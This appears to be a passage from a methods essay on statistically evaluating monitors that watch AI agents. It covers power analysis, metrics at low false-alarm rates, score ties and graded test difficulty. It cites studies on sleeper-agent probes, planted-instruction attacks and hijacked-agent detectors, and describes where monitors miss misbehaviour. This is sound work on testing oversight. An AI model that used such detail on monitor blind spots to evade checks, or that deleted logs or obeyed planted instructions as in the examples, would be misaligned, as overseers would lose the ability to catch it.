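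*powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool that calculates how many cases DeLong's test needs to compare two AUROCs, and pROC has a function for the same purpose. By default, the pROC function estimates the variance from existing scores for the two monitors. If both monitors had an AUROC of 1 in a pilot study, the estimate is 0, which is useless for planning, so the evaluator has to enter an assumed model of the scores instead.

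The required sample can be large even when AUROCs are far from 1. In simulations of medical tests, *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (2012) found that separating AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 with 80% power required 1,421 cases in total, while separating 0.70 and 0.80 required 326. These numbers do not apply to AUROCs near 1, where estimates are less noisy but the largest possible difference is also smaller.

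### Scoring a deliberately weakened monitor

A power calculation relies on assumptions about the scores that may be wrong. The evaluator can check the test more directly by making a deliberately worse copy of her monitor and scoring both versions on the same runs. To make the copy, she could use a smaller model with the same prompt or show the same model only half of each transcript. If the original has an AUROC of 1 and the weakened copy has 0.99, the test is too coarse to compare monitors that differ as much as these two do.

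She first needs evidence that the change makes the monitor worse. A smaller model may be just as good at spotting the misbehaviour, in which case equal scores would be correct. She could check by comparing the two versions on a few harder runs where the original monitor makes mistakes. If the changed version does much worse than the original on those runs but equally well on the main test, the main test is too easy.

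The result of a test with half-transcripts depends on which half she removes. If an agent deletes a log file near the end of a run, a monitor that receives only the first half may have nothing to detect. A score of 0.99 would then suggest that something other than the deletion reveals the label. If she removes the harmless half instead, the monitor is still given the deletion, which may be enough to identify the run. She should cut the ordinary runs in the same way, so that the length of the remaining text doesn't reveal the label.

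Weakening the monitor to several degrees is more informative than weakening it to just one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original monitor catches all 100 positives, while copies given a half, a quarter and a tenth of each transcript miss 2, 5 and 20 positives respectively. Comparing each copy with the original gives exact McNemar p-values of 0.5, 0.0625 and less than 0.0001. The test clearly detects the loss of nine tenths of the transcript but not the loss of half. If a rival monitor then ties with the original, the test could have missed a difference as large as the one between having the whole transcript and having half of it.

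She should also score the unaltered monitor twice, because a language model can give different scores to the same run. Any differences between the two passes are noise. If the two passes differ on four positives, then four differences between the original and the weakened copy are no evidence that the test can distinguish them.

An evaluation that can tell a monitor from a weakened copy can detect that particular loss, but a rival monitor may fail on different runs or by a smaller amount, so the evaluator still needs the power calculation for the smallest difference that matters to her.

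### Two power studies from outside agent monitoring

The power analyses in the two studies below show how to report a null result, though neither study concerns monitors of AI agents.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) evaluated AIPR, a commercial system that Georgantas founded and runs. AIPR uses a language model to score the quality of scientific manuscripts, and the study used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated papers that a machine-learning conference accepted from those it rejected. Before collecting data, Georgantas simulated the study for a range of true AUROCs. With 100 papers, the study had an 80% chance of showing that AIPR was better than random if its true AUROC was about 0.67. The label-shuffling formula gives nearly the same answer. With 50 papers in each class, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of 0.058, and 0.5 + 2.80 ×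 0.058 = 0.66.

If the system had failed to beat chance, this calculation would have let readers conclude that its true AUROC was probably below about 0.67. Without the calculation, they could not have known whether the system performed poorly or the study was too small. In fact, the system scored 0.87 on the 100 papers.

Georgantas also tested whether the full system was better than a one-paragraph prompt to the same model, which is similar to comparing a monitor with a weakened copy. The prompt alone scored 0.80. The full system scored 0.07 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.16 and a p-value of 0.09. According to a power analysis that Georgantas added after seeing the results, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.10. The 100 papers were therefore too few to show whether the system beat the simple prompt, though they were more than enough to show that it beat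 chance.

Georgantas correctly concludes that the comparison shows neither superiority nor equivalence, but also says that the prompt separates accepted from rejected papers "indistinguishably" from the full system, and argues from this that the underlying model's intelligence is not what limits such tools. A true gap of 0.16 would also fit the data, and that would be a substantial improvement. Anyone reporting a null result should give the interval and the smallest detectable difference alongside it, and should not later treat the result as a tie.

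In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested a method for detecting whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The method trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate suspect questions from questions the model has probably not seen. Braun planted signals of known size in simulated activations and counted how often the method found them. It found signals of size 1.5 on the study's scale 86% of the time in one simulator and 78% in another. By size 3 it found all of them in both simulators, but it missed most signals smaller than about size 1. Each estimate came from only 40 to 60 simulated datasets, so detection rates near 80% are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

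Braun argues that a null result should always come with such a detection floor. The method found no signal in four comparisons on real models with well-matched texts, and Braun concluded only that any signal was too small for the method to detect. Braun also could not convert the planted sizes into the number of times a model had seen a question, so readers can't tell how much exposure the method might miss. Evaluators of monitors can avoid this problem by stating the detection floor in practical units, such as the extra share of positives that a worse monitor would miss.

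Checking only the false-positive rate would not have revealed the lack of power. Braun's method includes a correction for superficial differences between the two sets of questions, based on a text feature that the researcher chooses. When Braun replaced a good feature with a poor one in simulation, power fell from 0.825 to 0.450, but the false-positive rate, measured with no planted signal, stayed at or below 5%.

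The simulations also left out a source of variation that mattered on real models. The correction for superficial differences is an estimate, and on real text its variation was 1.3 to 1.6 times the chance variation that the significance test allowed for. When Braun included this variation, the p-value of one apparent detection rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so the detection was no longer significant. The simulations had used a feature that matched the true difference between the texts, while the feature available for real text only roughly approximated it.

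An evaluator who simulates monitor scores can make a similar mistake. If she draws every score independently, she ignores that runs from the same template resemble each other and that a monitor may score the same run differently the second time. Both effects can reduce the power of the real test, so she should measure them in a small pilot and include them in the simulation.

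## Measuring detection at the false-alarm rates a user can afford

A user can only run a monitor at thresholds that flag few enough runs to review. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and its reviewers have time to read 100 flagged runs. Even if every flag were false, the FPR could not be much above 1%. AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and about 99% of that range is too high for the company to use.

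Because AUROC averages the detection rate over all FPRs, two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at low FPRs. In a hypothetical example, monitor A scores 1% of ordinary runs above every misbehaving run, monitor B scores 1% of misbehaving runs below every ordinary run, and both rank all other runs perfectly. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. Monitor A catches no misbehaving runs at any threshold that keeps its FPR below 1%, while monitor B can catch 99% of them with no false alarms.

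A monitor that reads every run resembles a medical screening test. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that screening requires a very low FPR, while a test for a fatal disease may allow a slightly higher one if it catches nearly everyone who is ill. The limit can be even stricter in computer security. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023) reports that experts put the tolerable FPR for anti-virus software at about one in 10,000 or lower. False alarms take up reviewers' time and, as *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) points out, can make people less willing to respond to later alarms.

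### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest alternative to AUROC is the TPR at a fixed FPR. The evaluator chooses an FPR, such as 1%, finds the threshold at which that share of negatives raises an alarm, and reports the share of positives above it. With 1,000 negatives and an FPR of 1%, the threshold is just below the tenth-highest negative score.

*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks anyone who presents a classifier for detecting misaligned models to report its TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It responded to Anthropic's work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when they encounter a trigger, with AUROCs of 97% to 99%. Monte M, one of the researchers, reported in *All of Monte M's Comments + Replies* that the TPR was 96.8% at an FPR of 5%, 89.5% at 1% and 25.6% at 0.1%. If the scores had followed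 bell curves of equal spread, the first two figures would imply a TPR of about two thirds at an FPR of 0.1%. The real drop was much steeper, so an evaluator should not extrapolate to FPRs lower than those she has measured.

A TPR measured at one FPR doesn't give the TPR at other FPRs, and it is noisy when negatives are few. Suppose a monitor has a class separation of 2, so its true TPR at 1% FPR is 0.37. The evaluator has 100 negatives and sets the threshold at the second-highest negative score, so that exactly one negative raises an alarm. In 95% of such tests, the threshold's true FPR will be between 0.24% and 5.4%, and its true TPR between 0.21 and 0.65. By comparison, AUROC measured on 100 runs per class would usually be within 0.04 of its true value.

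Choosing the threshold on the test set also makes the result too optimistic, because a user has to choose a threshold before seeing the runs it will apply to. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) therefore recommends fixing the threshold on separate data, then reporting the TPR and FPR it produces on the test set.

Some users can review only a fixed number of runs and have no particular FPR in mind. The evaluator can rank all the runs, take that many from the top, and count the positives among them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used a fixed review budget to compare detectors of false success, which occurs when an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. With the same budget, classifiers based on word counts found four to eight times as many false successes as the best language-model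 judge.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR. Evaluators usually divide it by that FPR, which gives the average TPR over the range and makes the maximum 1. In the example of eight runs, the TPR is 2/3 at every FPR below 1/5, so the partial AUROC up to an FPR of 20% is 2/3 × 1/5 = 0.133, or 0.667 after the division. Chance level after the division is half the chosen FPR, which is 0.1 in this example, compared with 0.5 for the full AUROC.

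Averaging over a range of FPRs reduces the noise but can hide a failure in part of the range. Suppose one monitor catches no positives at FPRs below 1% and all of them at higher FPRs, while another catches 90% of positives at every FPR up to 10%. Both have a partial AUROC of 0.9 for FPRs up to 10%, but the first monitor is useless to a user who can tolerate only 0.5% false alarms. The result also depends on where the range ends. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that this choice can strongly affect comparisons between two disease markers, and that such comparisons may lack statistical power.

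*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* evaluates classifiers that detect attempts to get information about biological weapons from a model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy, so they averaged the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. This gives the range from 0.1% to 1% the same weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On this measure, the monitor that catches nothing below 1% FPR scores 0.5, and the other scores 0.9.

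### What the perfect score could mean in use

None of these metrics removes the ceiling for the evaluator whose monitor ranked all 200 runs perfectly. The monitor's TPR is 1 at every FPR, so its partial AUROC is also 1, with or without a logarithmic scale. She can still calculate which levels of precision in use are consistent with her results.

The monitor flagged none of her 100 negatives, which gives a 95% upper bound of 2.95% on the FPR. Suppose the true FPR is that high and the monitor catches every positive. If 2% of 10,000 runs are positive, it flags all 200 positives and about 289 of the 9,800 negatives, so precision is 0.41. If 0.1% are positive, it flags 10 positives and about 295 negatives, so precision is 0.03 and reviewers would read about 30 harmless runs for each one that contains misbehaviour.

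Those figures assume a TPR of exactly 1, which she has not shown either. For 95% confidence in both error rates at once, the upper limit on each rises to 3.62%, and the lowest precision falls to 0.35 at 2% prevalence and 0.026 at 0.1%. These are worst cases, and her results are also consistent with a precision close to 1. To show that at least half the alarms would be true at 0.1% prevalence, she would have to establish that the FPR is at most about 0.1%, which takes roughly 3,000 negatives with no false alarms.

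The same arithmetic applies to published monitors. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors that look for rogue behaviour by agents. The best, a prompted language model, caught 95.4% of positives with an FPR of 5.6%. At the test's prevalence of 8.1%, that gives a precision of about 0.60. *StepShield* describes this prevalence as realistic, but precision would be only 0.26 if 2% of runs were positive, and below 0.02 if 0.1% were. A cruder monitor in the same test caught 86% of positives but also flagged 78% of negatives. Its precision was 0.089, compared with 0.081 for flagging runs at random.

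### High AUROC with low detection

Gao measured how far AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm budget can diverge. The study covers four prediction tasks:

- whether a user's request concerns a high-stakes situation
- whether a model will refuse a request, judged before it writes anything
- whether an agent will carry out malicious instructions planted in a tool's output
- whether a browser agent will fail its task

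Gao compared monitors that read only visible text, monitors that read a model's activations, and joint monitors that combine the two. Gao trained each monitor on one set of data, fixed its thresholds on another, and applied them unchanged to a test set. A threshold met the 5% or 10% budget only if the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate, measured on the data used to fix it, was within that budget. The table gives the joint monitors' results, with test-set false-alarm rates in brackets.

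| Prediction task | AUROC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Obeying planted instructions | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| Browser task failure | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had decided in advance that a useful monitor should catch at least 80% of positives at both false-alarm budgets, and none did. AUROC also understated how much some monitors differed. On high-stakes requests, the text-only monitor's AUROC was 0.940, 0.017 below the joint monitor's, but at the 5% budget it caught 37.8% of positives while the joint monitor caught 64.2%.

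The monitors fell short for different reasons and need different remedies. For browser tasks, Gao's 23 independent negatives were too few to certify any threshold. Collecting more would solve that problem, but the monitor might have others.

The refusal monitor's main problem was that many positives scored no higher than the most suspicious-looking negatives. Gao had 372 negatives for setting the threshold, and adding more would not have been enough without better separation between the classes among the highest scores. Even when Gao dropped the confidence requirement and used a nominal 5% threshold, the monitor caught only 74.8% of refusals.

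The result for high-stakes requests seems to have both causes. With only 69 negatives, Gao had to set the 5% threshold at the highest negative score, and the false-alarm rate on the test set was only 0.7%. The monitor would probably have caught more than 64.2% at an actual rate of 5%. If the positive and negative scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 would catch about 78% at that rate, so a larger calibration set might not have raised detection to 80%.

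For planted instructions, the test cases differed from those used to set the threshold, and more data from the same source would not correct that difference. The joint monitor raised false alarms on 20.0% of negative cases at a threshold meant to allow no more than 10%. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* proposes a score for such results. It takes the TPR and subtracts the amount by which the FPR exceeds its target, divided by that target. With a TPR of 0.579 and an FPR twice the target, the joint monitor would score 0.579 − 1 = −0.42, which is worse than the 0 of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

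Another monitor that Gao tested on the same task had an AUROC of 0.922, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. This is partly because the AUROC ranks single attempts by the agent, while the detection figures count whole cases of ten attempts each. To avoid a false alarm on a case, the threshold must be higher than the scores of all its harmless attempts. Gao did calculate the AUROC by case for the main activation monitor, and it was 0.803. The result shows that a high AUROC for attempts doesn't guarantee useful alarms for cases, but not that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 on cases would catch none of them.

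AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm limit can move in opposite directions. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to maximise partial AUROC up to a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse monitor for that limit. Gao calls the result exploratory because the test results were already known when the experiment began. Training for a 5% limit instead reduced detection at that limit from 71.9% to 57.4%.

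These results are a reason for caution about AUROC, but they don't estimate how often monitors fail. Gao was the sole author and did not choose the four tasks at random. The analyses of high-stakes requests and refusals were retrospective, and the two planned studies were small. The test on planted instructions used only one kind of attack and had 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 Gao had required in advance. Only two tasks involved agents, and one of those concerned failures rather than deliberate misbehaviour.

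### How false alarms accumulate over a run

A monitor that scores every step of a run has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n harmless steps raises one independently with probability p, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a monitor has an FPR of 5% per step and its false alarms are independent across steps, about 40% of benign ten-step runs will trigger at least one. Steps in a real run are rarely independent, and without that assumption the rate could be anywhere between 5%, if the same runs trigger an alarm at every step, and 50%, if no run triggers more than one. A step-level FPR therefore does not determine how many runs the reviewers will have to read.

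If steps are independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of runs requires a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per step for ten-step runs and about 0.01% per step for 100-step runs.

*AgentForesight* (2026) tested monitors that audit runs of several cooperating agents as they unfold and try to flag the step where a run goes wrong. General-purpose language models prompted to do this raised false alarms on 43% to 98% of safe runs. If a run had ten independent steps, a false-positive rate of 5.5% per step would be enough to raise a false alarm on 43% of safe runs. A model trained for the task raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs and found the right step in 60% of unsafe runs.

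The evaluator can avoid assuming that steps are independent by giving each run its highest step score, then setting the threshold from the scores of negative runs. This accounts for any dependence between steps, as long as future runs resemble the ones she used. *E-valuator* (2025) instead uses sequential hypothesis testing to control the chance that a successful run raises a false alarm at any point.

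The threshold depends on how many attempts count as one case. When Gao counted only the agent's first attempt at each case with planted instructions, the text-only monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases with false alarms limited to 5%. When Gao counted all ten attempts, the monitor caught 2 of 38 at the same limit. Gao reset the threshold each time, but the extra attempts also changed which cases were positive, so the drop is not due only to accumulating false alarms. Still, a company that lets its agents retry tasks can't rely on a detection rate measured on single attempts.

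### When many runs share the top score

A user can't always choose a threshold with the FPR she wants, because language models often give scores as whole numbers, such as 0 to 10, and give many runs the same score. All runs with the same score fall on the same side of any threshold. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) explains that the number of distinct scores limits the number of operating points, however well the scores rank the cases.

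Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 runs, of which 200 are positive. It gives its top score, 10, to 150 positives and 294 negatives (3% of the negatives). It gives a 9 to the other 50 positives and 490 negatives (5%), and lower scores to the remaining negatives. With ties counted as half, AUROC is 0.975. But if the user flags only the runs that score 10, she gets 444 runs, and any higher threshold flags none. She cannot isolate the most suspicious 1%, and no threshold gives an FPR between 0 and 3%.

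Software that draws a straight line between the points of the ROC curve would report a TPR of 0.25 at an FPR of 1%. The user can achieve those rates only by reviewing a random third of the runs that scored 10. Evaluators should say whether a reported operating point comes from a real threshold or from random selection among tied runs.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give two answers the same quality rating. It tested 12 models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 rated the better answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it tied 42.5% of them. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced the ties to 27.1%. When scoring the same answer repeatedly, even the most consistent models gave their most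 common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Suspicion scores may tie more or less often than quality ratings, so evaluators should count the ties in their own data.

One remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives one run a probability of 0.7 for a 10 and 0.3 for a 9, the average is 9.7. If the probabilities for a second run are 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 9.95. The most likely rating is 10 for both runs, but the averages rank the second higher. In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, such averages usually identified the preferred answer at least as well as the printed ratings did, although the method failed for one model that did not follow the required format.

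Averaging may help less if the monitor reasons before giving its score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that written reasoning often concentrates the probability on one rating, so the average is close to the printed score. Finer scores also help only if the extra digits carry information about misbehaviour, since random decimals would break every tie without improving the monitor's ranking of runs.

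### When AUROC is the better summary

AUROC is more useful when nobody yet knows how harmful misbehaviour is, how common it is or how many alarms the reviewers can handle. The developer of a public benchmark, for example, may not know whether users will tolerate false alarms on 5% of runs or 0.1%. Choosing one FPR for all users could favour a monitor that does badly at the rates many of them need.

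Škvára and colleagues measured how much performance a user loses on one metric by selecting a detector with another. They tried many settings of four algorithms that detect unusual data points, and compared the combination each metric selected on each dataset with the best one available. For a user who needs a high TPR at an FPR of 1%, selecting by AUROC lost 2.4% of the best achievable TPR on average. Selecting by TPR at an FPR of 5% lost 4.5%, so measuring TPR at the wrong low FPR was worse than using AUROC. Selecting by partial AUROC up to an FPR of 5% lost only 0.9%.

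Selecting by AUROC did not always beat selecting by the TPR at the wrong fixed FPR. When 5% of the training data were anomalies, selecting by AUROC lost 5.2%, selecting by the TPR at 5% FPR lost 4.6%, and selecting by partial AUROC lost 1.1%. Škvára and colleagues selected and scored the detectors on the same test data to isolate the effect of the metric, so a real user would also lose something to sampling noise. They also found that the four algorithms ranked in the same order on average under most metrics, which suggests that AUROC is often adequate for a broad comparison of methods.

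An evaluator who knows only a rough range of false-alarm rates that users will tolerate could therefore report partial AUROC over that range, along with the TPR at a few FPRs within it. With only 100 negatives, she can't estimate the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. AUROC may then be the only one of these measures precise enough for comparing monitors, though it won't show whether any of them meets a false-alarm limit that strict.

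## Making the test cases harder by degrees

A perfect score gives the evaluator no errors to study. She can get some by building several versions of her test, each harder than the last. To make a version harder, she can shrink the change in the agent's behaviour, choose negatives that look more like misbehaviour, give the monitor only part of each run, or make the violation milder. She can then plot the monitor's score against difficulty. The harder versions also restore some of the statistical power lost at the ceiling.

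### Reading a difficulty curve

Suppose her simulator lets her set how much misbehaving agents differ from ordinary ones. At the full difference, monitor A has a class separation of 8 and monitor B has 4. The table is based on the assumptions that separation shrinks in proportion to this difference and that scores follow bell curves of equal spread.

| Size of change | A: AUROC | A: TPR at 1% FPR | B: AUROC | B: TPR at 1% FPR |
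|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| half | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.921 | 0.37 |
| quarter | 0.921 | 0.37 | 0.760 | 0.09 |
| eighth | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.638 | 0.03 |

With the full change, the two AUROCs differ by only 0.002, which a test of 200 runs would rarely detect. With a quarter of the change, they differ by 0.16. Each of B's scores matches A's score one row further down, so B needs a change twice as large to do equally well. This factor of two holds at every level, while the gap in AUROC depends on which level she tested.

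Monitor A's AUROC is nearly the same for the full and half changes, so both levels are at its ceiling. A steep drop after a flat stretch like this suggests that the monitor relied on one obvious sign, which the harder level removed. If a monitor can use many kinds of evidence, its AUROC should fall more slowly as the misbehaviour gets subtler.

She should decide what counts as failure before scoring, because the point at which a monitor fails depends on the metric. If a monitor must have an AUROC of at least 0.9, A passes with as little as a quarter of the change. If it must catch half the positives at an FPR of 1%, A needs at least half of the change to pass.

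Each level should use the same underlying tasks, so that a change of task can't cause a drop in the score. Each level also needs enough runs. With 20 positives and 20 negatives, an AUROC of 0.92 is uncertain by about 0.09 either way, which is more than the drop in B's score between the full and half changes.

### Smaller changes

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a much simpler agent than a language model, a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. They recorded 20 flights for each of nine kinds of disturbance, which always began at step 166 of at most 500. Each detector scored every step, and the AUROCs measure how well it ranked disturbed steps above steps at the same times in undisturbed flights.

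Random sensor noise, sensor dropouts, scrambled readings and an abrupt shift in the readings were almost trivial to detect, and the best detector scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on them. At the other extreme, the best score was 0.697 when the readings arrived late, and 0.636 when the craft's movements were exaggerated only while the main engine was in use. A detector that tracks statistics of recent readings would have looked nearly perfect in a test with noise alone, where it scored 0.999, but it scored 0.533 and 0.489 on these two disturbances.

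These nine disturbances differ in kind, and their order of difficulty became clear only from the results. To get a true difficulty curve, Mittag and colleagues also varied the strength of one disturbance that exaggerates every change in the craft's state. The detector in this test predicts the next state and uses its prediction error as the score.

| Exaggeration of each change | AUROC | FPR when catching 95% of disturbed steps |
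|---|---|---|
| 120% | 0.927 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.882 | 0.29 |
| 60% | 0.826 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.714 | 0.56 |
| 15% | 0.608 | 0.70 |

This curve has no flat stretch, so every level gives some information about the detector. The numbers come from one simulated environment and one trained agent, and do not measure how well monitors of language-model agents would do.

Mittag and colleagues added a control that evaluators of other monitors could copy. They took undisturbed flights and labelled every step from 166 onwards as disturbed. A detector that responds only to disturbances should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these false labels. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, had 0.812, and five others had between 0.64 and 0.68, because their scores tend to rise during a normal flight. The first detector's mean AUROC over the nine disturbances was 0.901 when late steps of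 disturbed flights were compared with early ones. It fell to 0.539 when disturbed steps were compared with undisturbed steps at the same times, so nearly all the detector's apparent skill came from the passage of time.

An evaluator whose monitor scores single steps can label the later steps of each ordinary run as misbehaviour and compute AUROC in the same way. If the result is far from 0.5, she should compare misbehaving steps only with ordinary steps at the same position.

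A curve may also fall because the harder runs no longer contain enough evidence for any monitor to do well. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by building difficulty levels with a known best possible score. In its test, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant replies with either that customer's own detail or one leaked from someone else's record. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it.

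At the hardest level, both values come from the same list and a coin toss decides which one belongs to the customer. A leaked address then looks exactly like a correct one, so no monitor can beat chance from a single transcript. At easier levels, a share λ of the leaks have the wrong type of value, such as a blood group in place of an address. The total variation distance between leaks and correct replies is exactly λ, and the best possible balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and 1 minus the FPR) is

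1/2 + λ/2

Nine language models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, scored at chance when λ was 0, which was the best possible score at that level. When λ was 1, a 20-line program that checked the type of value scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. In a further test at that level, telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%, but the same instruction left them at chance when λ was 0. If the best possible scores had not been known, the models' poor results at both levels would have looked much alike, even though better instructions could improve only the results at λ = 1.

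### Harder negatives

An evaluator can also make a test harder by leaving the positives alone and changing the negatives. Easy negatives raise AUROC by an amount she can calculate. AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative. If a share w of the negatives are easy, that negative is easy with probability w, so

AUROC = w × AUROC against easy negatives + (1 − w) × AUROC against hard negatives

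Suppose 90% of the negatives are trivial and a monitor ranks every positive above them, but its AUROC against the other 10%, the hard negatives, is 0.6. Its overall AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. If it guessed at random between positives and hard negatives, it would still score 0.95. Raising its AUROC against hard negatives from 0.6 to 0.8 would raise the overall score by only 0.02.

The remedy is to report a separate AUROC for each kind of negative. When the overall AUROC is exactly 1, as it is for the evaluator's 200 runs, each separate AUROC must also be 1, but some may be based on very few runs. If only two of her 100 ordinary runs resembled misbehaviour, perhaps because a user had asked the agent to delete files, she has only two correct results for that kind of run, and the 95% upper bound on its FPR is 78%. Bringing that bound below 5% would take 59 such runs with no false alarms.

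The mix of negatives also affects precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that look for agents acting on an attacker's instructions. One detector, a logistic regression on which tools an agent used and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the training positives, it flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless runs in the test set and 39% of hard negatives. If 2% of runs were these attacks, its precision at that threshold would be 0.117 with only ordinary negatives and 0.039 with only hard ones. A company therefore needs to know how much of its agents' legitimate work looks suspicious before it can predict how many alarms will be false.

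Ecologists have the same problem with models that predict where a species lives. The positives are places where people have found the species, and the negatives are other places on the map. Extending a map of an alpine plant to include a desert adds many negatives that almost any model will rank correctly. Lobo and colleagues found that adding negatives far from the known locations raises AUROC, according to *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019) simulated species at three levels of rarity and found that enlarging the map affected AUROC but not AUPRC (*The area under the precision-recall curve as a performance metric for rare binary events*).

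The earlier example of eight runs, in which the monitor misranked one of 15 pairs, shows why. Adding 45 harmless runs that all score below the original eight increases the number of pairs to 150 without adding a mistake, so AUROC rises from 0.933 to 0.993. Average precision stays at 0.917, because precision at each positive depends only on the runs that score at least as high.

AUPRC can still be inflated if easy negatives replace hard ones. If the harmless run that scored 70 had scored 5, both metrics would have been 1. A simulator that never produces ordinary work that looks suspicious has this effect. Sofaer and colleagues, who favour AUPRC for rare species, also warn that no single metric gives an absolute score comparable across datasets.

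### Shorter excerpts

Giving a monitor only the beginning of each run makes its task harder and also tests how early it could raise an alarm. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for classifiers that predict whether an agent will fail its task, rather than whether it will deliberately misbehave. At each excerpt length, it compares classifiers that use the structure of the run with classifiers that use only its size. Tests of misbehaviour monitors also need this control.

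The structural features describe which earlier steps each step depends on. The table gives AUROCs for 376 coding runs, half of them failures. A "simple" size model assumes that the effect of size is a straight line, while a "flexible" one allows a curve.

| Features | First 25% of run | 50% | 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size (simple) | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.671 | 0.655 |
| size (simple) and dependencies | 0.738 | 0.763 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
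| size (flexible) | 0.794 | 0.813 | 0.819 | 0.824 |
| size (flexible) and dependencies | 0.800 | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.818 |

Dependencies seem valuable when added to the simple size model, raising AUROC by 0.10 when only a quarter of the run is available. When added to the flexible model, they raise it by 0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.020. Zhao and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because they chose the flexible model after seeing the simple model's results.

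The classifier that combines flexible size and dependencies scores almost as well on a quarter of the run as on all of it. This doesn't establish early detection, because size alone gives nearly the same flat line. Failed coding runs tend to be shorter, and the size of a 25% excerpt reveals the run's final length. As with step position, an evaluator can avoid this leak by cutting every run after the same number of steps from the start, provided all the runs are at least that long.

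On 660 customer-service runs, where size predicts failure less well, all four classifiers scored between 0.61 and 0.68 at every length. Adding dependencies to the flexible size model made no clear difference until the whole run was available, when it raised the score by 0.045 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.082).

Zhao and colleagues separately checked whether position alone could predict the labels. The task was to find tools that an agent's configuration granted but its job didn't require. In one of the six data sources, the necessary tool always came first in the list, so a rule that accepted the first tool and flagged the rest found all 510 unnecessary tools with no false alarms. A language model's F1 of 0.990 on that source is therefore not evidence that it understood what the agents needed. The position rule was not perfect on the other five sources.

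Short excerpts can also have the wrong labels. If an agent behaves normally for 40 steps and then steals a file, an excerpt of its first 20 steps contains no theft. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) gives every step the label of the whole run when testing single-step measures. It notes that the early steps of a bad run can be harmless, and presents the test as deliberately strict. Suppose half the positive excerpts end before the misbehaviour begins and look just like ordinary excerpts. Even a monitor that ranks all the other positives perfectly will have an expected AUROC of only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The evaluator should record the step where misbehaviour starts and separately score excerpts that end before it.

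### Milder violations

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) replaces the binary label of "misbehaviour" or "no misbehaviour" with a severity scale from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to an organisation). Apollo, which develops and tests monitors, used a language model to insert failures of a chosen severity into real coding sessions, then filtered out implausible results. The 2,904 runs cover exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions and broader security problems.

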